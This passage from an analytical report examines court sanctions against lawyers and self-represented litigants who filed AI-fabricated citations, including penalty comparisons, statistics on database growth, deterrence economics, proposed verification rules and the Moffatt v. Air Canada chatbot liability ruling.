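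National Law Review suggests that such awards may give opponents a financial incentive to police each other's filings. The incentive looks modest in this case. MacMull waited almost sixteen months for an award smaller than his bill, and first had to try to settle with a lawyer who, he said, gave him "the runaround".

### Should the client have lost the case?

Failla made no finding that Affable knew about the false citations or her warnings. She relied on Link v. Wabash Railroad, a 1962 Supreme Court decision holding that a lawyer's acts and omissions bind the client. The usual defence of this principle is that the client chose the lawyer. If the client didn't bear the consequences of the lawyer's misconduct, they would fall on an opponent who had no say in the choice. In this case, Flycatcher had spent time and money on Feldman's filings.

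But a fee award can cover that loss, and a default judgment gives Flycatcher much more, since it no longer has to prove that Affable did anything wrong. Rule 11 forbids judges to impose a monetary sanction on a represented client for the lawyer's bad legal arguments. A default judgment isn't technically a fine, and Failla also used her inherent power, but Affable may end up owing damages because of those arguments.

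The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice, but that remedy may not be worth much. A malpractice client generally has to prove that a competent lawyer would have got a better result, so Affable would still have to argue the trademark case, at its own expense and against its former lawyer. Failla reduced MacMull's fees because Feldman had little money. Unless he has insurance, his lack of money would also limit what Affable could recover.

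Deterrence is a weak justification too. A client could be expected to supervise a lawyer's billing or deadlines, but few clients could tell a fake citation from a real one. On the facts Failla found, the judgment is easier to defend as lawful than as fair. She wrote that she had considered lesser sanctions, but she did not explain why it would not have been enough to remove Feldman from the case, make him pay, and give Affable a deadline to hire another lawyer.

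### The range of penalties

Most penalties are milder. In July 2026 an English judge, Mr Justice Sweeting, found that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had cited two nonexistent cases in extradition appeals. Rowe's *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* reports that the judge accepted the CPS's apology and warned against using AI for research without oversight. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes several harsher American orders from early 2026.

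| Penalty | Case and date | What the judges ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | CPS extradition appeals, July 2026 | Accepted an apology and warned about unsupervised AI |
| Fine | Whiting v. City of Athens, early 2026 | $15,000 from each lawyer |
| Fee award | Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort, 31 March 2026 | More than $55,000 to the opponent's lawyers |
| Struck brief | Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, 30 March 2026 | Struck the briefs and dismissed the claims for good |
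| Disqualification | Rivera v. Triad Properties, 31 March 2026 | Removed the lawyer and his firm from the case |
| Suspension | Rivera v. Triad Properties, 31 March 2026 | Barred the lawyer from one federal court for three months |
| Referral | Park v. Kim, 30 January 2024 | Sent the lawyer's conduct to a grievance panel |
| Default judgment | Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, 5 February 2026 | Ruled against the lawyer's client |

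Judges often combine several of these sanctions. In Heimkes, an Alabama case, the judge also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, and ordered that for twelve months the decision be filed in every case in which the lawyer appears. In Rivera, also from Alabama, the lawyer and his firm had to pay more than $47,000 in fees in addition to the suspension. Each lawyer in Whiting owed $15,000, three times the whole penalty in Mata. But UIC Law Library picked these orders as noteworthy from more than 220 federal cases in three months, so they are weak evidence of what a typical offender pays.

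Courts can also hold lawyers responsible when someone else used the chatbot. In Couvrette, a lawyer from outside Oregon could appear only alongside a local one. The judge found that the local lawyer had not participated meaningfully in the case, and ordered that lawyer to pay 15% of the fees for the struck briefs, or more than $14,000. The out-of-state lawyer owed the rest, over $80,000.

In Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority, decided on 5 December 2025, an Illinois court penalised the law firm more heavily than the partner who drafted the brief. The plaintiffs had reported that a key case in the firm's post-trial brief seemed to have been "invented out of thin-air". The firm, which has about 440 lawyers, apologised and blamed the partner. She replied that other partners had reviewed her draft, as she had known they would. The lead lawyer argued that only one of 58 citations was false, and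 said he did not regard checking cases as part of his final review. The plaintiffs then found fourteen places where the brief misstated what a case had held, and further hallucinations in two earlier filings. Mondaq reports that the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the partner $10,000, while UIC Law Library gives the firm's share as $49,500.

The firm had a written policy that required lawyers to review AI output meticulously. The partner had published a warning about unverified AI, and another court had already sanctioned her for at least twelve invalid citations. The court made the firm pay the larger sum, which put the cost on the people who could have changed how the firm reviewed its briefs.

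### What counts as fabricated

The Illinois court punished false descriptions of real cases, but other judges define fabrication much more narrowly, as something close to pure invention. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, decided in April 2026, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein considered two briefs by Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces his definition, which counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was both absent from the location Lindsay cited and unrelated to her point.

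Gorenstein's definition excluded relevant cases cited with a wrong volume or page, correct references with a wrong case name, and cases on the right topic whose holding Lindsay had completely mischaracterised. He called the last of these "grossly misleading" and said they might deserve sanctions. His definition would also have excluded Blackwell v. Eskin, a real decision that a Pennsylvania lawyer cited for a rule it does not discuss, if the volume and page were right. It would have included Feldman's Himmelstein citation, because a similarly named case exists but is reported elsewhere and concerns a different law.

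The narrow definition made it easier to establish how the errors arose. A wrong volume number may be a typo, but a case that does not exist has fewer innocent explanations. Gorenstein thought the cases could plausibly have come only from a person who deliberately made them up or from an AI system. Lindsay denied having any human help, so he concluded that she had used AI and had not checked the results.

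He fined her $2,500 and, like Failla, gave heavy weight to what happened after the fabricated citations were discovered. He had ordered her to describe in detail how she wrote the briefs, but she described her "typical" process. While the matter was pending, she filed two more fabricated citations in an appeal, and her opponent identified eight false ones in another of her filings.

Feldman also repeated the offence in the same court after a warning, and his client lost the whole case. The comparison is imperfect because a magistrate judge ordinarily cannot end a lawsuit without the trial judge. Even so, the lawyers' conduct alone does not easily explain the gap between the two penalties. Rule 11 limits how severe a penalty can be but sets no fixed scale, so each judge decides how much is enough to deter.

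### The English approach

In England, which has no equivalent of Rule 11, the High Court enforces the duties lawyers owe to it through an inherent power called the Hamid jurisdiction, after a 2012 case. It applied this power to two cases at once in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a judgment given by Dame Victoria Sharp on 6 June 2025.

Frederick Ayinde had sued a London council for failing to house him while it reviewed his claim to be in priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited a case called El Gendi to argue that such a failure breaches the council's duty. The case does not exist, and its reference number belongs to a ruling on a charity's business rates. The Independent's *UK judge warns of risk to justice* reports five fake cases in all. In the second case, a claim of about £90 million involving Qatar National Bank, the papers cited 18 nonexistent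 cases. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. Sharp found it "extraordinary" that the lawyer depended on the client for legal research.

She held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. She also expects heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that judges will ask about them in future hearings.

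English law requires a different mental state for each penalty. A wasted costs order makes a lawyer pay for expense caused by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct, so an English judge can impose one for carelessness, without the finding of bad faith that Failla needed. Prospect magazine noted that another judge had already made such an order in Ayinde's case without deciding whether Forey had used AI. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the person who filed the material knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Deliberately putting false material before a court to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

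Sharp wrote that public criticism alone will rarely be enough, but the judges stopped well short of the heaviest options. Moore (2025), in *Use of AI-generated fake cases in court could lead to sanctions*, reports that they referred Forey to the barristers' regulator and Al-Haroun's solicitor to the solicitors' regulator, and decided not to start contempt proceedings against Forey. Forey had denied using AI, and Sharp found that she had given no coherent explanation.

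On 29 October 2026, in R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), the High Court dealt with a fabricated citation in a prosecutor's record of a decision. A 14-year-old boy was challenging the CPS's decision to continue prosecuting him for something he had allegedly done at 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the senior prosecutor's written record of that decision, from April 2026, cited a nonexistent case, "R v J [2024] EWCA Crim 3529", three times. The boy's lawyers discovered this after the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing.

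The prosecutor said she had meant a real ruling from 15 years earlier, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited non-existent precedent in High Court*. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the boy's challenge because the false citation made no difference to the outcome. *The Guardian* understood that the false citation had come from an AI answer to an internet search. The CPS held an internal review and reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

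Nobody had written this record to persuade a judge, and for more than five months the boy's lawyers could not check it. The CPS might never have disclosed it if the boy had not gone to court.

### People without lawyers

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), barrister Matthew Lee provisionally attributes 64% of his 100 entries to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The entries include suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee cautions that the figures do not show which group makes errors more often.

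Judges usually warn these litigants. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal in London considered a family case in which a mother representing herself had cited authorities that did not exist. She accepted that she had used AI, and the judges cleared her of intending to mislead them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025).

Courts are lenient with self-represented litigants partly because many of the penalties apply only to lawyers. A judge cannot suspend someone who has no licence or refer them to a professional regulator, and wasted costs orders apply only to legal representatives. Disqualifying litigants from representing themselves would leave them with nobody to argue their case. Judges can still impose fines and costs orders, but many people go without a lawyer because they have little money.

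It is harder to show that litigants without lawyers were at fault. Rule 11 applies to them, but it requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", which include their lack of legal training and, often, of access to a legal database. Where a sanction requires bad faith, the judge would have to find that the litigant knew about the risk of fabricated citations or consciously avoided learning of it. A first warning makes that finding, and therefore a penalty, easier if the litigant does it again.

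A fake case costs the opponent as much to check when a self-represented litigant files it as when a lawyer does. If the court only warns the litigant, the opponent usually bears that cost.

### Why developers do not appear in these orders

None of these orders requires anything of the company that made the AI system, because the powers behind them do not extend to it. Rule 11 covers lawyers, law firms and parties, § 1927 covers lawyers, and English wasted costs orders cover legal representatives. The developer did not sign the filing and is not a party to the case, so anyone who wants to hold it liable has to bring a separate lawsuit.

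Some offenders have tried to blame software. Lindsay suggested that Lexis's AI features might have produced her citations, but Gorenstein rejected this because she offered no evidence. By contrast, the CPS told the judge in the extradition appeals that AI was probably the immediate source of the false cases, but that the "operative cause" was its own lawyer's failure to check them.

Because lawyers have a duty to verify their citations, judges have little reason to investigate which AI program invented a false case. Once a judge has found that the lawyer did not read the cases, identifying the program would not change the penalty. Feldman named vLex, Paxton AI and NotebookLM at his hearing, but Failla attributed the false cases to AI without deciding which program had invented them. Gorenstein did not identify a program either.

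## Whether court sanctions reduce fabricated citations

Courts have penalised people for fabricated citations since 2023, and the number of known cases has since grown from a handful to more than 2,000. This growth is weak evidence that the penalties failed, because the total also rises when more people draft with AI and when opponents and judges get better at catching errors.

### What the public count includes

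Most figures in this debate come from Damien Charlotin's database. He includes a decision only if it addresses AI use in "more than a passing reference", but an entry may record only a warning. Readers send him cases, so the total also depends on what they notice and how much time he has.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren’t as Bad as You Think* (2026) found 982 in early March, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 in October. The last column below is calculated from these totals.

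| Date | Cases listed | Source | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | Willison | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government | 2.7 |
| 3 March 2026 | 982 | eDiscovery Today | 4.2 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin | 6.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill | 5.0 |

The newest total, also from October 2026, is the 2,203 that Demir cites. The database was still growing quickly by then, but its growth was no longer accelerating.

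Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This could be the first sign that something is reducing fabricated citations, though there are two reasons for caution.

Some cases enter the database late. Of Demir's 2,203 cases, 939 date from before 2026, but the database listed only 712 at the end of 2025, so about a quarter of the older cases were added afterwards. The count for a recent quarter therefore tends to be low at first, and Keckley's article appeared less than four weeks after the third quarter ended.

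Rulings can come months after the brief they concern. The penalty in Mata came 16 weeks after the brief, and the default judgment in Flycatcher took more than seven months. Many of the decisions from spring 2026 probably concern papers filed in 2025, so a fall in that quarter is weak evidence of the effect of penalties imposed in 2026.

### Who files them

In the United States, people without lawyers account for about 60% of the known cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, downloaded the database in October 2025 and found 160 cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. Later counts from the same database give nearly the same split.

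| Date of download | Lawyers | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | 114 | 160 | 42% |
| 3 March 2026 | 257 | 412 | 38% |
| 12 October 2026 | 587 | 885 | 40% |

The March figures come from eDiscovery Today and the October 2026 figures from Vaquill, which also counted the lawyers' cases by year and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Vaquill is a vendor, so its count deserves some caution, but it is roughly in line with the Fifth Circuit's figure of 239 lawyer cases in February 2026. By Vaquill's count, cases grew almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If the rest of 2026 continues at the same pace, the year will end with about 465, a little more than twice the 2025 figure.

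In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. They came from 129 firms and government offices, because some cases involved more than one. Half of these offices (50.4%) were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

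These figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so their lawyers would make up much of any list. Comparing the risk would require knowing how many AI-drafted briefs each kind of firm files. Chatbots could also produce just as many false cases for large firms, where librarians or junior lawyers may catch them before filing.

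Five of the lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family lawyer whom courts criticized in four cases within 30 days. For those five, the first incident did not prevent the second, though some of the cases may have overlapped.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of known cases is the product of four quantities:

known cases = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those with a fabrication × share of those detected

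Deterrence is supposed to reduce the third quantity by making people check their drafts, and it may also reduce the second if people stop using chatbots. A hypothetical example shows how much the total can still rise.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafted with AI | 10% | 30% |
| AI-drafted filings with a fabrication | 2% | 1% |
| Fabrications detected | 5% | 20% |
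| Filings with a fabrication | 200 | 300 |
| Known cases | 10 | 60 |

Known cases could rise from 10 to 60 even as the error rate per AI-drafted filing halves and the number of false filings rises by half. The falling error rate would encourage someone who wants to know whether lawyers have become more careful, but a judge would care more about the rising number of false filings. Neither change can be worked out from the number of known cases alone.

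A fall in the total can also mislead. If judges in the later year tired of the subject and wrote about only half as many of the fabrications they found, known cases would drop from 60 to 30 with no change in what people filed. Charlotin's workload could also lower the count. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that he was adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September, and that "It's really starting to feel a bit too much".

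There is some evidence on the first two quantities. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases from 2008 to 2025. The share brought by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. The average number of cases they brought per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number brought by lawyers fell by 3.2%. The increase sped up over time, as one would expect if people were gradually adopting a new tool, but the study does not prove that AI caused it.

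To estimate how many of these plaintiffs used AI, Cohen-Sasson measured three features of writing style in their complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The study set a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT and counted how many more exceeded it afterwards. The excess was 13.9% of the complaints that people wrote freely rather than on a court's form. These complaints contained markedly more citations than the others, which gives a chatbot more chances to make an error. If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation is about 10% in a document with 10 citations and about 26% in one with 30.

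Detection has probably improved, because judges now know what to look for and opponents have learned that they can recover their fees. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) questions whether this explains the growth in cases, since better detection should also have turned up many fabrications in filings from 2023 and 2024. But hardly anyone has a reason to reread the briefs in a closed case. Even if someone did, an old fabrication would enter the database only if a court then wrote a decision about it.

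The third quantity, the share of AI-drafted filings with a fabrication, matters most for deterrence but has the least evidence. Measuring it would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings from different periods, and none of the counts above comes from such a sample. Cohen-Sasson's collection of 12,842 complaints would be a useful starting point, but the study measures style and outcomes rather than whether the cited cases exist.

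With the invented figures above, 0.2% of all filings contain a fabrication in the earlier year and 0.3% in the later one. By the usual statistical formula, a researcher would need about 39,000 filings from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the researcher could first pick out the AI-drafted filings, where the rate falls from 2% to 1%, about 2,300 from each year would be enough. Checking that many would be a lot of work, but a funded research team with access to Westlaw could readily do it.

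Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a cheaper proposal by Oliver Roberts, who wants courts to report every AI-related sanction to the office that administers the federal courts. This would replace a volunteer's list with a more complete one, though it would still miss fabrications that nobody caught.

### When it pays to check

There is no good data on error rates, so another approach is to ask whether the penalties are large enough to change lawyers' behaviour. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment* in 1968: people break a rule when they gain more than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

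For a lawyer with an unchecked brief, the gain is the time saved. Let c be the cost of checking, p the chance that the brief contains a fabrication and someone catches it, and F everything the lawyer would lose as a result. Checking pays if

p × F > c, which is the same as F > c ÷ p

Suppose checking a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour, or $900, and an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of being caught with a fabrication. The total penalty then has to exceed $900 ÷ 0.05 = $18,000 for checking to be cheaper on average. That threshold rises to $90,000 if the chance is 1% and falls to $4,500 if it is 20%.

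Most fines are far below $18,000. According to Vaquill, 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers have a recorded dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. A $3,000 penalty would make a $900 check worthwhile only if the chance of being caught were at least 30%. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict that found more than $1.15 million in recorded monetary sanctions. The article also gives 1,100 American cases for the 18 months to June 2026. If the money relates to roughly the same cases, the average is about $1,000 per case, including those of self-represented litigants, who usually pay nothing.

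So the money alone would not persuade the lawyer in the example, but F includes much more than money. Vaquill counts 116 lawyer cases with a professional sanction, about one in five, and a suspension can cost a lawyer months of income. A search for the lawyer's name may turn up the ruling for years, and clients may leave. Nobody seems to have measured these losses, but they could easily exceed $18,000 for a lawyer with an established practice. They may be smaller for someone whose clients never look up their lawyer.

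Under the model, better chatbots also make deterrence harder. If the chance of a fabrication in an unchecked brief halved, p would fall to 2.5%, and the penalty would have to exceed $36,000. By Becker's logic this isn't necessarily bad, because unchecked briefs would do less harm on average, but the duty to read every cited case would still be harder to enforce.

Legal Reader argues that uneven penalties encourage people to take risks, since some may expect only a light penalty. Penalties do vary. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which a dissenting judge of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, wanted to sanction a lawyer for "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations", while the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. But the problem is that the average penalty is low, or that people believe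 it is. In Becker's model, unevenness alone doesn't tempt people, because someone who is indifferent to risk responds only to the average penalty, and someone who dislikes risk fears an unpredictable penalty more than a fixed one with the same average.

### What the model leaves out

Deterrence depends on how likely filers think they are to be caught. Schwartz did not believe that ChatGPT could invent a case, so he saw almost no chance of being caught, and the threat of even a large fine would have done little to deter him. Publicity can correct this belief, so the first well-known penalty may have done more to reduce fabricated citations than the later, larger ones.

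Ignorance of the risk is a weaker explanation now than it was in 2023. Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of cases entered the database after the American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, issued a formal warning about AI tools in July 2024. Some lawyers may still not realise that such warnings apply to software they use. According to Social Science Space, the tools in the known incidents include Grammarly, which many people use just for proofreading.

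Haste is harder to fix with a warning. In September 2025 the news site 404 Media published an article on how 18 lawyers caught using AI explained themselves. Pfefferkorn's summary of it describes lawyers struggling with heavy caseloads, illness and caring duties, and with how far to trust co-counsel, junior lawyers and support staff. The article also found the profession "under great pressure to use AI". In the model, c is not always $900, because the night before a deadline, three hours of checking may mean filing late, and the client can lose the case as a result.

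These explanations deserve some skepticism, because lawyers facing a penalty have an incentive to mention illness or overwork rather than admit they weighed the odds of being caught. But in some cases the behaviour looks more like haste than calculation. A Louisiana lawyer asked Claude to correct a brief after his law clerk warned him that the first draft contained fabricated quotations, and he filed the result without reviewing it, The Straits Times reports. Rereading it would have taken little time compared with the risk. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

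### Have harsher penalties worked?

Some judges have concluded that the early penalties were too light. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana, quoted by Liu and colleagues, found that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Fines have since gone up. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge described the usual range as $1,500 to $5,000, Bloomberg Government reports, and in December an Oregon court fined a lawyer $15,500. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers to really pay attention.

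There might have been many more cases without the sanctions. Judges cannot easily tell, because they see only the people who were not deterred. A lawyer who read about Mata and then checked their citations never appears before a judge for filing fake ones. The Indiana court knew that people had kept filing fabrications after others had been punished, but it could not know how many would have done so without the sanctions.

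Lawyers and self-represented litigants offer a rough comparison, because courts punish lawyers much more. By March 2026, at least 24 self-represented litigants had received monetary sanctions in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. That is about 6% of the 412 cases that eDiscovery Today counted that month. If penalties strongly deterred the people who face them, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of known cases, but their share barely changed between October 2025 and October 2026. Cohen-Sasson's figures make the evidence for deterrence look slightly weaker still. They show that over a somewhat earlier period, self-represented litigants were bringing more lawsuits and lawyers were not, which would tend to lower lawyers' share even without deterrence.

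This is weak evidence, since lawyers may have taken up AI faster over that year, or their opponents may have started checking citations more carefully. It counts against a large and rapid effect of sanctions on lawyers, but a modest effect is still possible. A better study would compare courts that began imposing heavy penalties with similar courts that did not, using random samples of filings from before and after the change.

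### Rules that require verification

As an alternative to raising penalties, several courts and regulators have adopted or proposed rules requiring filers to confirm that they have checked their citations. UNC Law Library notes that Florida has adopted a rule requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The Texas and California rules were still proposals when Demir described them in October 2026.

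The Fifth Circuit considered a different rule but decided against it. The rule would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text. Such a rule invites disputes over whether someone used AI, which is hard to prove and which lawyers such as Lindsay in New York have contested. It also lets someone who used only a proofreading program certify honestly that no AI was involved. The Florida wording avoids both problems because it applies regardless of how the filer found the case.

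For lawyers in federal court, a verification rule adds little to their legal duty, since signing a filing already certifies a reasonable inquiry. In practice, the rule helps filers who did not know about the risk, because they must read and sign a specific statement while they can still check their citations. It also makes bad faith easier to prove later, because anyone who signed without looking up the cases has made a false statement to the court.

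Pfefferkorn would go further and require a declaration in every case in every court and training in every state, but expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file false citations anyway. That seems right, because a tired lawyer who doesn't check citations can also sign a declaration without thinking about what it means. Such a rule affects that lawyer only through the penalty for breaking it.

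Lawyer Ex Machina describes a proposal by Shay Elbaum that demands more than a promise from filers. Anyone who cites an unpublished case would have to attach a copy. Filers would then have to try to find the case, and their opponents could read it without paying for a database. The Mata lawyers did submit copies that ChatGPT had invented, but only after the court ordered them to produce the opinions, and submitting a forged opinion is a much more deliberate act than pasting in a citation. The burden would be heaviest for self-represented litigants, because many unpublished cases are hard to find outside the commercial databases.

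### Cheaper checking

In the worked example, reducing the cost of a check has the same effect as raising the penalty. If software cut that cost from $900 to $150, the penalty would need to exceed only $3,000, the median Vaquill reports. Computing is already cheap enough. The most expensive text-generating model in Demir's experiment cost about 66 cents per 1,000 questions, although those were short multiple-choice questions and a full check takes many more steps. Most of the remaining cost is for access to the cases and a person's time to read what the software flags.

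Courts could also check citations themselves when a document is filed. This would make fabrications more likely to be caught, even when the opposing party can't afford to look for them. A clerk could send a brief back for correction before the other side had spent money answering it, so a penalty would often be unnecessary. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a judicial system already at its limit, and automatic screening would spare judges some of the searching they now do by hand.

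False alarms are the main difficulty with screening, because a court that rejected every flagged brief would turn away people whose citations were real. The court could more safely ask the filer to confirm or replace the flagged citation. Filers might also fix only the nonexistent cases, which screening catches best. Vaquill recounts a similar response without any screening in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, the Oregon case, where the court criticised a "correction" that deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported.

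Free access to case law would reduce the cost of checking for people without subscriptions and fill the gaps that mislead software. But it has not been enough in Canada, where anyone can look up a recent decision in a free national database. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) counted 111 Canadian decisions by March 2026 that flagged fictitious citations. The Straits Times later reported that Charlotin's database had 173 cases from Canada and 1,116 from the United States, which has about eight times as many people, so known cases per person were somewhat more common in Canada.

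Free access makes it easier for filers to check their citations, but also for everyone else to catch fabricated ones, so Canada could have fewer fabrications than the United States and still have more known cases. The Canadian figures do show that many people will not make a free search that takes a minute, so the cost of access was not what kept them from checking.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton recommend open case law and better instructions for self-represented litigants. They warn that if courts only raise penalties, people without lawyers may give up AI, while professionals who can pay for databases continue to benefit from it. American courts already publish guides for people who represent themselves. Liu and colleagues want these guides to explain that chatbots invent cases and how to check a citation, which would reach at least some litigants before they file.

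## Liability for false statements by a company's chatbot

Lawyers are responsible for fabricated citations because they sign the filings that contain them. A company's customers, however, have no professional duty to check its chatbot's answers. If a customer loses money by acting on a false answer, a court may have to decide whether the company should pay. The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

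### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page on the site, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip.

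Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and paid $794.98 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) to fly out the next day and later $845.38 to fly home. An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for much of the winter. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the linked page, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree. Air Canada said it had offered a $200 goodwill coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

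Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on 14 February 2024 from written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02 within 14 days, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt did not name a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of causing someone a loss by carelessly giving them false or misleading information. Following a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, he required Moffatt to prove a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

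Rivers held that Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that it therefore had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.

He could decide this question quickly because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page, and the airline's representative had already conceded by email that the answer was misleading.

The finding of negligence was more debatable. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not discuss how Air Canada had built, tested or monitored the chatbot, so he came close to inferring carelessness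 from the wrong answer itself. A company with records of regular testing and quick corrections would have a better defence than Air Canada did.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and found this reasonable, because a customer has no way of knowing that one section of a website is right and another wrong. He found this even though the chatbot's answer included a link, which a stricter judge might have expected a customer to click before spending more than $1,600.

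The last element was loss, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and used the $380 its employee had quoted as the fare. The table shows the loss recalculated from the fares, taxes and charges in his decision.

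| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 |
| Price with a $380 base fare | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 |

Rivers awarded Moffatt $20 too little because two of the sums in his decision are each wrong by $10, to Moffatt's disadvantage.

### What Air Canada argued

The "separate legal entity" argument attributed to Air Canada is Rivers's description of the airline's position. He wrote that Air Canada argued it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. "In effect", he wrote, the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which Air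 Canada was responsible.

Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have protected it if a human employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer by telephone. Employers are generally liable for such mistakes, so the argument was weak regardless of a chatbot's legal status.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its contract terms with passengers. The airline described the terms but did not supply a copy, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. He did not have to decide whether a clearly worded disclaimer would have protected the airline, so another company could still raise that defence if it submitted its contract.

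### How little the ruling binds others

The order binds only Air Canada, and only towards Moffatt. Moffatt could file it with the Provincial Court of British Columbia and enforce it like an order of that court to collect the money, but this would not make the tribunal's reasoning a binding precedent for judges or other members of the tribunal.

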